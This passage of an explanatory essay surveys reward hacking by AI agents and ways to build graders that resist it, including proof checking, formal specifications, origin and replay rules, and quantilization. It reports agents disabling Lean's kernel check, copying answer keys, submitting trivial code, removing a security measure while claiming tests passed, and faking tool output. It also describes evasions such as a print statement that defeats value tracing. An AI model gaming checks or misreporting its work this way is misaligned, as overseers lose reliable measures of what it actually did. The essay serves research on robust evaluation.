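An axiom list is less useful if the kernel never checked the proof. Zheng and colleagues describe a theorem-proving task in Terminal-Bench 3 where the agent's source file turned on a debugging option that skips the kernel check, then offered an expression of the wrong type as the proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, but the option was in the submitted source, so the rebuild skipped the check too and the agent got the full reward of 1.00. The maintainers could ban that option, but Zheng and colleagues argue that this would block one exploit and leave the agent in control of the checker's configuration.

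A tool called lean4checker addresses part of the problem by replaying stored proofs through the kernel. But Kudryashov and Rute (2025), discussing the DeepSeek fault on the Lean community's chat, noted that the fake proofs passed lean4checker too, because Lean had never stored the theorem and there was nothing to replay. So a grader also has to confirm that the required theorem is present.

The most thorough check in Lean's manual is a program called comparator. The grader's owner writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the agent's proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file. SplitBench likewise separates running code from judging its outputs. With comparator, the agent's settings stay in the sandbox. The manual recommends comparator only for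 high-risk uses such as prize competitions. Reinforcement learning arguably belongs in that category, and the manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

Even comparator depends on the kernel, and the kernel has had bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though comparator was not vulnerable to it. Days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It exploited a missing check in the kernel, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that such a proof could get past comparator.

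Running a second kernel helps, though less than one might hope. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, through an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Kumar's proof had to defeat two different programs and did, so a grader can't multiply two small failure rates together as if an attacker chose proofs at random. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, is pursuing a more lasting remedy by trying to prove in Lean that a Lean checker is correct. That work has already uncovered one bug of this type.

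Once the theorem is given, proof checking does well on most of the five tests. The kernel applies the same rules to every theorem, and a single proof contains all the evidence needed to find a bad step. Proof checking does hinder some legitimate work, because external checkers can't confirm proofs that rely on compiled code, which is sometimes much faster. Its record against an adaptive adversary is mixed. People working with AI found two kernel bugs within about a week, but the Lean developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, and anyone can recheck a saved proof with the corrected kernel. If a false proof has already earned a reward, its effect on training is harder to undo. Proof checking does worst on coverage, because most of what people want from agents, including the slicing feature, is not stated as a theorem.

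### Two specifications of a slice

Someone therefore has to translate the request. Let `s` be the string, `i` the start, `j` the end, `k` the step and `r` the result, and consider only positive steps for now:

```
requires 0 <= i <= j <= |s| && k > 0
```

Here `|s|` is the length of `s`. A first attempt at a postcondition might require every character of the result to come from the part of the string between the start and the end:

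```
ensures forall n :: 0 <= n < |r| ==> r[n] in s[i..j]
```

This seems reasonable, and it rules out the bug from earlier, an interpreter that ignores the start and returns `"ace"` for `"abcdef"[1:5:2]`. The letter `a` isn't in `"bcde"`. A stronger version fixes the length of the result and the position that each character comes from:

```
ensures |r| == (j - i + k - 1) / k
ensures forall n :: 0 <= n < |r| ==> r[n] == s[i + n*k]
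```

The division rounds down. For `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` the length is 5 / 2, or 2, and the characters are those at positions 1 and 3.

| Result for `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` | Weak postcondition | Strong postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `"bd"` (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| `"ace"` | rejects | rejects |
| `"eeee"` | accepts | rejects |
| `""` | accepts | rejects |

The last row is the most damaging because a function that always returns the empty string meets the weak postcondition for every permitted input. An agent can therefore submit one line of code with a valid proof.

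The strong version allows exactly one result for each permitted input, but it doesn't fully specify the feature either. The `requires` line excludes negative steps, so a program could return anything for `"abcdef"[::-1]` and still verify. The specification would also be wrong for the customer whose unusual dialect makes `"ace"` the right answer, because Dafny would accept only programs that return something else.

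### What a model learns from weak specifications

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows that training finds such gaps. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for specifications derived from a collection of programming problems. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. In one, called Cowbell Packing, the only condition on the answer was

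```
ensures result >= 0
```

and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. Dafny was right to accept it. Tan describes three patterns in the answers:

| Pattern | Flaw in the task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition barely restricts the result | Returned a constant or did nothing |
| Specification leakage | A helper function or condition in the task already contains the answer | Called the helper or branched on the condition |
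| Optimising for the build | Programs that compile but fail verification get partial reward | Wrote templates that compile |

These differ in how much harm they do. In the leakage example, the task was to calculate an area of farmland, and the specification included a function that computed it. The model called that function, so its program was correct for every permitted input. That is a failure if the purpose was to teach the model to find algorithms, but not if someone just wanted the area. The Cowbell program is useless to anyone. The problem with the templates comes from the partial reward, and no specification, however good, would fix it.

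Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the rise in reward was spurious, but the next experiment suggests it was a lot. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful to the original problem, not too easy, and mostly free of leaks. On these, the same kind of training reached 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. Part of the drop reflects harder tasks. With so few successes, the model also had less to learn from. A larger model that could see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks, although Tan changed too many things at once to attribute the result to any one of them.

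### Rewarding specifications that exclude more

Two other projects trained models on the reverse task, writing a specification for an existing program. In this task, a model can exploit the reward by writing a weak specification. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) at first rewarded any specification that compiled and that Dafny could verify against the program. The share that verified rose while the quality of the specifications kept falling, because the model left out whatever was hard to prove.

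Their remedy was an additional reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. With `ref` for the reference and `new` for the model's version, Dafny has to prove two implications:

```
ref_pre  ⇒  new_pre
ref_pre  ⇒  (new_post ⇒ ref_post)
```

The new specification must cover every input the reference covers, and on those inputs it must exclude every result the reference excludes. If the strong version in the slicing example is the reference, the weak one fails the second condition because it allows `""`. This requirement stopped the decline in quality and only slightly lowered the share verified. On a harder set of programs unlike the training data, Dafny verified 14.0% of the specifications from the largest model, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

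However, the reward measures a specification only against its reference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference required only that the item be in the list if the program returns true, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. A model trained with a Re:Form-type reward added the requirement that the program return true if the first item in the list has the name. This made the specification stronger than the reference, so it earned full marks, and the model had no incentive to cover the other items.

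SpecRL uses the program's own behaviour as ground truth instead. An AI model proposes inputs, the system runs the program on them, and the model then proposes wrong outputs that a careless specification might let through. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the wrong outputs might be 3, 14 and 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but allows the other two. The reward has four parts:

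```
0.05  if the answer contains usable code
0.15  if it compiles
0.30  if Dafny verifies it
0.50  × the share of wrong outputs it rejects
```

Without a further rule, a model could write `ensures true`, which any program satisfies, and score 0.50, while an honest attempt that compiles but fails verification scores only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to vacuous clauses like this and to any answer that assumes what it should prove or changes the program. The ban on vacuous clauses is a patch, and it may not catch a disguised version such as `ensures |r| >= 0`, which is true of every string. The score for rejected outputs is more robust because it doesn't depend on how a clause is worded.

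The reward has to cover both verification and the rejection of wrong outputs. When Huang and colleagues dropped the reward for verification, a small model's specifications rejected 29% of wrong outputs instead of 22%, but fewer of them verified than before the training. This makes sense, because the specification `ensures false` rejects every output, right or wrong. With the full reward, their 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on programs unlike its training data, up from 18.2%, compared with 17.6% under the Re:Form type of reward. The share of specifications that verified nearly doubled, but only to 10.4%.

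These wrong outputs could also screen specifications before anyone uses them for grading. One wrong but positive answer to Cowbell Packing would have shown that its postcondition was too weak. The tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250, or five cents per program. But generating them requires a working program, and any mistakes in that program carry over into the tests. If the slicing interpreter returns `"ace"` for `"abcdef"[1:5:2]`, the system will treat `"ace"` as correct and may reward a specification for rejecting `"bd"`, the right answer.

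### Proving a task broken before an agent meets it

Sometimes a task's tests contradict its description, so no honest submission can pass. In one case from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a task required a security measure that resets a user's session, but someone had altered a test to fail if the measure was present. The agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard looks for such contradictions in advance. One AI agent reads the description and the code, without the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can be run like a program. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Suppose the description of the slicing task calls for Python's behaviour, but a mistaken test expects `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` to be `"ace"`. The specification computes `"bd"`, so Lean can certify that no implementation satisfies both the specification and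 the test. The proof is a simple calculation that anyone can recheck without trusting the agents, but rechecking it doesn't show whether the translations are faithful.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of the altered tasks and found weaker evidence in another 6%. It wrongly passed 8.1% and gave no verdict on the rest. A panel of AI judgements wrongly passed 39.8%, but it raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3%, compared with 6.0% for SpecGuard). Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8%. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol certified eight of 22 real conflicts from GitHub.

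Nearly all of the 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined came from errors in translation. The step that connects the specification to the tests caused 69% of them, and Lean's proof checking caused none. The researchers also read 60 of the specifications behind successful certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious.

SpecGuard does nothing about weak tests, because they don't contradict the description. For example, it would have no contradiction to prove in the token-counting test from Terminal-Bench, because an honest answer satisfies both the test and the description.

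### Is a specification easier to get right than a program?

A sceptic can object that formal verification only moves the problem, and Tan makes a version of this point. A proof checker removes the need for a learned model to judge the work, but whoever writes the specification is still designing a reward. The verifier enforces the specification as written, which may not be what anyone intended. Formal verification fails the first of the five tests because every task needs its own specification.

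The best reply is that the specification is a better place for the gap than the tests. The strong postcondition for slicing takes two lines and covers more cases than the 109 inputs in DeepSWE's tests. A reviewer can read it before any agent starts work, and it applies to every later implementation of the feature. It also doesn't have to be secret, because an agent that has read it still has to write code that slices any string, whereas an agent that knows the hidden tests can hard-code the answers. Fermat's Last Theorem is the extreme case, since a reviewer has to read only the one-line statement and not the 13 million lines of proof.

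Specifications aren't always so short. One that SpecGuard generated, for a task about encoding international domain names, took about 190 lines and contained the whole encoding algorithm. Reviewing it is not obviously easier than reviewing the program. Writing a formal specification can also be slow, even for experts. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to verify a recent theorem in Lean, mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate result. A specification that can be reused across many programs also leaves more undecided about each of them. For example, "never access memory outside a live block" applies to every program, but an interpreter that always returns the empty string satisfies it.

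The cost of writing formal specifications is becoming a weaker objection. According to Yan and colleagues, two computer scientists spent about 220 hours writing specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. In 2026 SpecGuard translated tasks and their tests into Lean for an average of $0.26 per task. The comparison is loose because the scientists were more careful. Still, AI translation can be accurate on small, well-defined problems. On 187 competition-style tasks with specifications written by people, Lean proved 180 of SpecGuard's versions equivalent to the originals.

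Ordinary software requests are less complete than competition problems. In 51 of the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. A cheaper or more skilful translator can't recover that behaviour from the description, so somebody still has to decide what the software should do.

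## Can a rule about how a result was produced catch the rest?

A specification has to say what a correct result is, but a rule about how the result was produced might not. It would accept an answer that the agent worked out from permitted materials and reject one that it copied or made up, with the same wording for every task. A rule about stability would instead accept only work that still succeeds after a change that doesn't alter the task, such as renaming the objects in a puzzle.

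### Two runs with the same score

In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent gets noisy billing records from a telecom company and must work out which ones belong to the same customer. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs that both scored 1.00. In one, the agent wrote a program that matched the records. In the other, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the correct groupings that the grader uses, and converted them to the required format.

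A list of groupings contains no trace of how the agent arrived at it, so a stricter check of the final file wouldn't help. An origin rule conflicts with the integrity condition for graders, which requires the same score for an honest run and a copying run that end with the same file. An origin rule has to treat the two runs differently, so the grader must use information besides the submission. This is safe only if that information comes from a record the agent can't alter.

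How accurately exploits can be detected depends heavily on which record is checked. BenchShield logs events from outside the agent's control and uses them to decide whether an agent exploited a task. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs and was right on about 96% of those. On a separate sample, a language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the score was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

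With a trustworthy record of how the file was produced, the origin rule becomes a secrecy requirement. The agent should have submitted the same file if the correct groupings had been different and the billing records the same. Checking that the agent never obtained the groupings is enough, but a computer can't check that until someone lists what the agent may not obtain.

BenchShield works out much of a task's structure automatically and leaves the task's authors to decide whatever depends on meaning. For the billing task, they let the agent use the records but not the correct groupings, and they allow network access except to the published copy. They leave a reviewer to judge whether the agent inferred the groups or copied them. Such a list can easily miss something, since another copy may exist at an address nobody thought to forbid. The list also doesn't carry over to other tasks, because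 some tasks require the agent to read an answer key and extract answers from it.

### Where each number came from

It would be simpler to require a visible source for every answer, without listing the forbidden ones. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, try this on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Their method picks out the values in a submission that match the reference answer and looks for each one in the saved record of the run. Suppose a task asks for the price of a financial option and the right answer is 4.17:

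| Label | Where 4.17 appears |
|---|---|
| Derived | In the output of a command the agent ran |
| Given | In the prompt or a file the agent read |
| Typed | In text the agent wrote by hand |
| Ungrounded | In none of these places |

A value counts against the run if the agent neither computed nor read it, or if the agent copied it from the prompt when the task was to compute it. A language model votes three times on unclear cases and clears the value if the task allowed a direct answer.

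Across 97 tasks, this method flagged 10 runs by Claude Opus 5 and 49 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand all 63 flagged runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and upheld every flag. In 55 runs, the agent had supplied a required value with no computation or source anywhere in the run. In five, it had copied a value from the prompt. In the other three, the evidence was the agent's own admissions. In one of these, the agent admitted that it could not run the required software and had built results by hand to resemble the software's output.

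The hand checks show that the agents left no visible work, but that doesn't establish that they cheated. A model can do some calculations in its own reasoning, which the method doesn't trace, or it may remember a value from training. The 55 values matched reference answers that the agents had not seen, so at least some of them probably came from reasoning or memory.

The rule is also easy to get around. Sediqin and colleagues took runs that the method had cleared and inserted the reference value. The method flagged 36 of 38 runs where the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where a program had written it. An agent could pass by putting `print(4.17)` in a script and running it. If developers used this check as a reward, training would reinforce that trick once an agent happened to try it.

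### Making the result happen again

A grader doesn't have to reconstruct how the agent got a result if it can reproduce the result with the forbidden methods blocked. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search web applications for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker use a website to run JavaScript in another user's browser. For example, an attacker might post a comment containing a script, which the site then sends to everyone who reads the comment.

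The obvious check is whether a script runs in a browser. But the agent can read the application's source code and run commands on its server, so it can pass this check without finding a flaw. It can write a script straight into the database or inject one into the browser that performs the check. It can also log in as an administrator, whom some applications deliberately allow to add custom HTML. Lyu and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a trustworthy check:

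1. It is execution-grounded, meaning that the script must really run in a browser.
2. It is tamper-resistant, meaning that the agent can't fabricate the sign of success.
3. It is attacker-exploitable, meaning that a realistic attacker must supply the script and a victim's browser must run it.

In the RECEIPT system, the agent submits a program that plays the attacker and a list of simple actions for the victim, such as clicking a button. RECEIPT then starts a fresh copy of the application and changes the passwords of accounts with more privileges than the attacker should have. The attacker's program can reach the application only over the web. The program also receives a new random code for each attempt, and the finding counts only if a script in the victim's browser reports that code.

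Lyu and colleagues added these restrictions one at a time on 27 applications, with the same agent throughout:

| Check | Findings accepted | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 |
| A script must run in the browser | 111 | 10 |
| Also, the application starts fresh | 67 | 13 |
| Also, attacker and victim have only realistic actions | 32 | 14 |
| Also, attacker and victim have separate roles | 14 | 14 |

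The browser check alone had the lowest share of real flaws, because the agent often planted scripts by running commands on the server. The full system accepted 30 findings in the latest versions of 50 applications. All were real, and 24 were previously unknown. On 45 older versions with a known flaw, it confirmed the known flaw in 36% and only a different flaw in another 13%, with no false findings.

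RECEIPT restricts the route of the attack, not the agent's research. The agent may read the source code, experiment on the server or guess, as long as the attack itself works from outside. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than one about where an idea came from.

### New names for the same puzzle

The billing task could use replay too, if the agent submitted its matching program instead of the groupings. The grader would run the program in an environment that doesn't contain the correct groupings. But the agent could have copied them into the program as a table. The grader can rule this out by changing the data so that the table no longer matches it.

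Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, do this for logic puzzles about trains, under the name isomorphic perturbation testing. In a minimal puzzle, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions. Consider two answers:

```
A:  a train goes east if it has a red car
B:  train0 goes east
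```

A grader that checks only whether the answer picks out the eastbound trains accepts both answers. The test renames the trains `t1` and `t2` but keeps their colours the same. Answer A still picks out the right train, but answer B no longer picks out any train. An answer that passes the original puzzle but fails the renamed one is a shortcut.

In 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Some models made the list look like a rule, for example by writing "a train goes east if it has one of these cars" and then naming particular cars. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, because models that apparently lacked this training took none. But two of the three OLMo models that had it also took none, so the training doesn't always have this effect.

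In a more direct experiment, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one rewarded using the ordinary check and the other using the renamed puzzles. After 500 steps, the first model's reward was about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, than it would have been on renamed puzzles. For the second model, this gap stayed near zero.

That shows that renaming removes the incentive to list names, but not that the model learned good rules. The gap counts only answers that fail under new names. A model could also list each eastbound train's exact combination of colours and lengths, which would still pass after the renaming without explaining anything.

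The slicing task allows a similar change. If the grader replaces every letter of `"abcdef"` with the letter six places later, the correct slice `"ace"` becomes `"gik"`. For any one-to-one replacement of characters φ,

```
φ(s)[i:j:k] = φ(s[i:j:k])
```

A grader can check this equation without knowing any correct slices. A table of 109 copied answers fails when the new strings aren't in it. But the interpreter that ignores the start position passes, because it returns `"ace"` for `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` and `"gik"` for the same slice of `"ghijkl"`. An interpreter that always returns the empty string also passes. The rule catches answer leakage here but misses the weak check. The equation also doesn't hold for some string operations, such as sorting, because replacing the letters can change their order.

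### New values for public tests

Some changes alter the correct answer but not the task. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses such changes in a benchmark of 69 long software projects. Twenty of the projects follow a standard or tool through successive versions. The official tests for these are public, so an agent could copy the expected outputs. The graders therefore also run altered tests. For example, the altered tests for Ethereum, a blockchain, change account balances and computation limits to produce outputs the agent has never seen.

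Projects that aim to make code faster also need fresh inputs to stop submissions from storing outputs and returning them when an input repeats. When Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders, one submission used this method to make an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

Someone has to know the correct outputs for the altered tests. Zeng and colleagues can get them for every project from an existing source, such as an official specification, a reference implementation or the recorded behaviour of an older program, because other people had already decided what the software should do.

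Altered tests also can't catch a submission that gets its answers from someone else's working program. In another attack, the agent was supposed to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format. The submission instead unpacked and ran a compressed copy of the official compiler, which would give correct results on any input. The graders now search the agent's files for existing code, including inside compressed files, so they still need an origin rule. In a different task, using the official compiler would be the sensible solution.

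### Memory and the web

Knowledge from training is the hardest case for an origin rule, because using it produces no event to record. A model does nothing wrong if it types the speed of light from memory or remembers how Python slices strings. If it types the hidden tests' expected outputs from memory, the record looks the same. A rule that rejects those outputs because they have no source must also reject the speed of light.

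Altering the tests prevents a model from passing with remembered outputs, but the model can still pass with remembered code. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out memorisation, because their tasks come from public projects. Someone who just needs a working interpreter may not mind if the model remembered most of it, but that matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can write one.

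The same difference in purpose arose in RECEIPT. A real flaw is worth repairing wherever the agent learned of it. But measuring how well the agent could rediscover known flaws required safeguards that the replay rule could not provide. Lyu and colleagues removed the published descriptions and later code history, blocked outside network access, and used only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

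Looking something up on the web leaves a record, but it's often unclear from the record whether the agent should have done it. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. Zeng and colleagues block public network access in 56 of their 69 projects. Terminal-Bench allows it, and its maintainers report that the most common loophole is agents finding solutions online.

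Four runs in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, fall between copying and honest work. The agents downloaded Terminal-Bench's own solutions to their tasks, then carried out the procedures instead of copying the answers. One agent had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover and got what it needed from the published solution. A rule that only traces values could easily accept these results, because the agents did produce them by running commands. *K2-Horizon* counts the runs as reward hacking because they succeeded only with leaked information. Many evaluators would probably have called it research if an agent had found the same steps in a tutorial.

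### One rule for a family of tasks

All of these rules leave something for people to decide, but some require far fewer decisions than others:

| Rule | What someone must decide | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used no forbidden source (Zheng and colleagues) | Which sources it may use | For each task |
| Every value has a source (Sediqin and colleagues) | Whether the agent had to compute the value | For each task |
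| The attack works again from outside (Lyu and colleagues) | What a successful attack is, and who the attacker and victim are | For each type of flaw, then for each application |
| The answer survives new names (Helff and colleagues) | Which names carry no meaning | Once for all the puzzles |
| The program passes altered tests (Zeng and colleagues) | What to change, and the correct new outputs | For each project |

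None of them passes the first of the five tests, which requires a property that does not depend on what a program is for. RECEIPT and the train puzzles suggest a more modest aim, an invariant for one family of tasks. People decide once what success means for that family, and engineers then enforce the decision on every task in it. Parameterised queries are a precedent, since they protect only programs that query databases but still helped make SQL injection rare.

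Sharing the decision also saves work. RECEIPT has about 5,000 lines of code and serves 95 targets, although each target needs its own setup scripts and a choice of roles. SplitBench needed about 560 lines for the slicing task alone. Lyu and colleagues expect similar checks to work for other kinds of security flaw, but each kind needs its own sign of success. For a flaw that lets an attacker read files outside a permitted folder, the grader could plant a file containing an unguessable string and check whether the attacker can report that string.

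Within its family, RECEIPT does well on the second test, because the browser's report of the code makes a successful attack recognisable. But the roles have to be right, because RECEIPT will accept false findings if the listed attacker is a user whom the application trusts to write HTML. Value tracing does worse, because a number that a script calculated can look the same in the record as one the agent typed into the script.

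It is less clear how much legitimate work these rules reject. RECEIPT did not confirm a flaw in 23 of the 45 older versions. Lyu and colleagues say the agent either missed the flaw or couldn't build an attack that RECEIPT would accept, but they don't report how often RECEIPT rejected a real attack. Value tracing can reject a correct calculation if the model did it without running any code.

The evidence on adaptive adversaries favours replay over value tracing. The agent in the RECEIPT experiments got feedback on rejected findings and freely exploited weaker versions of the replay check, yet none of the 30 findings that the full version accepted in current software was false. With only 30 findings, the true rate of false ones could still be nearly 10%, and nobody had trained the agent against the check. A single `print` statement is usually enough to defeat value tracing.

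The main weakness of an invariant written for one family of tasks is its limited coverage. Value tracing flagged between 10% and 51% of tasks for the five models in the main study of Agents' Last Exam, but only 4.5% to 12.1% on Terminal-Bench, where many submissions are code and contain few values to trace. RECEIPT covers one type of web flaw. Adding a step to slices in ABS belongs to no comparable family, because it has nothing in common with most other feature requests except that somebody wants the program to behave differently.

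## Can limits on the agent's behaviour remove a class of exploits?

The reward for a request like the slicing feature will probably stay imperfect. Developers can leave the faulty reward in place and restrict what the agent may do to earn it. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the agent's policies or how strongly training optimizes the reward. Developers don't have to describe the exploits in advance, so a restriction could work against exploits of weak checks as well as tampering and leakage.

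### Choosing at random from the top tenth

An ordinary optimiser looks for the action with the highest proxy reward, however strange it is. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted policy, for example one that acts as a person probably would. It ranks that policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often the trusted policy would take it. An action can be a single command or a whole attempt at a task.

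Suppose a trusted policy finishes the slicing feature in 50% of attempts, gives up in 49%, and forges the test report in 1%. Forged reports score slightly higher than finished features, because honest work sometimes fails a test. The quantilizer then behaves as follows:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Finishes | Gives up | Forges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted policy itself) | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
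| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Some selection helps a lot, but with too much the agent does nothing but forge reports. The same arithmetic gives a general guarantee. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and *c*(*a*) the harm it does that the proxy misses. Keeping a fraction *q* can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/*q*, so

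```
Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q     and therefore     Σ Q(a)·c(a)  ≤  (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)
```

Expected harm is at most 10 times the trusted policy's when *q* = 0.1 and at most 100 times when *q* = 0.01. These bounds hold no matter which actions are harmful or how wrong their proxy scores are.

The second inequality requires *c*(*a*) never to be negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but not underrate it. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, so its average harm is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Its expected harm is then 100, although the inequality would limit it to twice the average, which is zero. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited,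 only exact imitation of the trusted policy has any guarantee. When the proxy can only overrate actions, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee, as Taylor had shown.

Carey also tried the method in three games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the ordinary agent in all three games, but in two of them they did somewhat worse than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game for which the theorem gave any guarantee.

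Best-of-*N* sampling, a simple relative of quantilization used with language models, generates *N* attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept attempt can be an exploit only if at least one of the *N* attempts is, so the chance of an exploit is at most *N* times the rate for a single attempt. If 1% of attempts are exploits and they always score highest, the chance with 75 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%.

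*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this kind of deterioration in models that control robots. As *N* grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too optimistic. Choosing among 75 candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that discards responses rejected by a learned safety filter, then picks the one with the highest reward from those that remain. Under some conditions, an unsafe choice becomes certain as *N* grows, even as the filter's wrong acceptances become vanishingly rare. Limiting how far selection can shift the distribution of responses stops this risk from growing with *N*, but it can't remove the unsafe responses the filter already lets through.

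Quantilizers are also harder to use with agents that take many steps. According to MIRI's summary, they behave poorly in repeated games, possibly because the bound weakens with each step. If an agent quantilizes each of five steps separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions can become 10⁵ times as likely as under the trusted policy. An exploit that the trusted policy commits once in 100,000 attempts could then happen every time. Quantilizing whole attempts avoids this, but with *q* = 0.01 it takes roughly 100 full attempts to produce one result. Training a model to act like a quantilizer directly would take less computation, but someone replying in the comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls that an open problem.

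### A penalty for leaving familiar ground

According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-*N* goes wrong when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. *Correlated Proxies* bases its approach on that observation. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they expect. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives like a person. An agent trained on average speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

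The main theorem compares a new policy π with a trusted base policy π₀:

```
ΔJ_true / σ_true   ≥   (1/r) · [ ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy  −  √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where   χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a)  −  1
```

- Δ*J*_true and Δ*J*_proxy are the changes in average true and proxy reward from π₀ to π.
- σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀, which put both changes on a common scale.
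- *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under π₀, and must be positive.
- μ(*s*,*a*) is how often π takes action *a* in state *s*, as a share of all its steps (with later steps counting for less), and μ₀(*s*,*a*) is the same for π₀.
- χ² measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero if the two behave identically, and the theorem doesn't apply at all if π does something that π₀ never does.

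If finished features and forged reports both score 1 on the proxy in the slicing example, the trusted policy's average true reward is 0.5, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.98. For a policy that always finishes the feature, χ² is 1, and the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.90. A policy that always forges the report has the same proxy reward, but its χ² is 99 and the guarantee falls just below zero. The formula penalises forging because the trusted policy rarely does it, without needing a rule that forging is wrong.

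This suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty, with a strength that depends on *r*:

```
maximise   J_proxy(π) − λ·√χ²     with   λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)
```

Since π₀ has no penalty and no change in reward, the best policy by this measure can't have less true reward than π₀, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has more. The theorem also requires an estimate of *r*, so somebody has to judge a sample of the trusted policy's work by the true standard.

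Developers already use a related penalty, based on the KL divergence, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's judgements of its responses. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes its actions than π₀ does. *Correlated Proxies* argues that this penalises very unusual behaviour too little. Always using an exploit that π₀ uses once in 10,000 attempts gives a KL divergence of 9.2 and a √χ² of 100, while always finishing the feature gives 0.7 and 1.

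A penalty on individual actions can also fail to reflect their cumulative effect. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy when compared action by action, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty depends on which states the policy visits as well as which actions it chooses, so it reflects the change in glucose.

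*Correlated Proxies* tests both penalties in five environments. Higher true reward is better, and the units differ from row to row:

| | Trusted policy | Trained on proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
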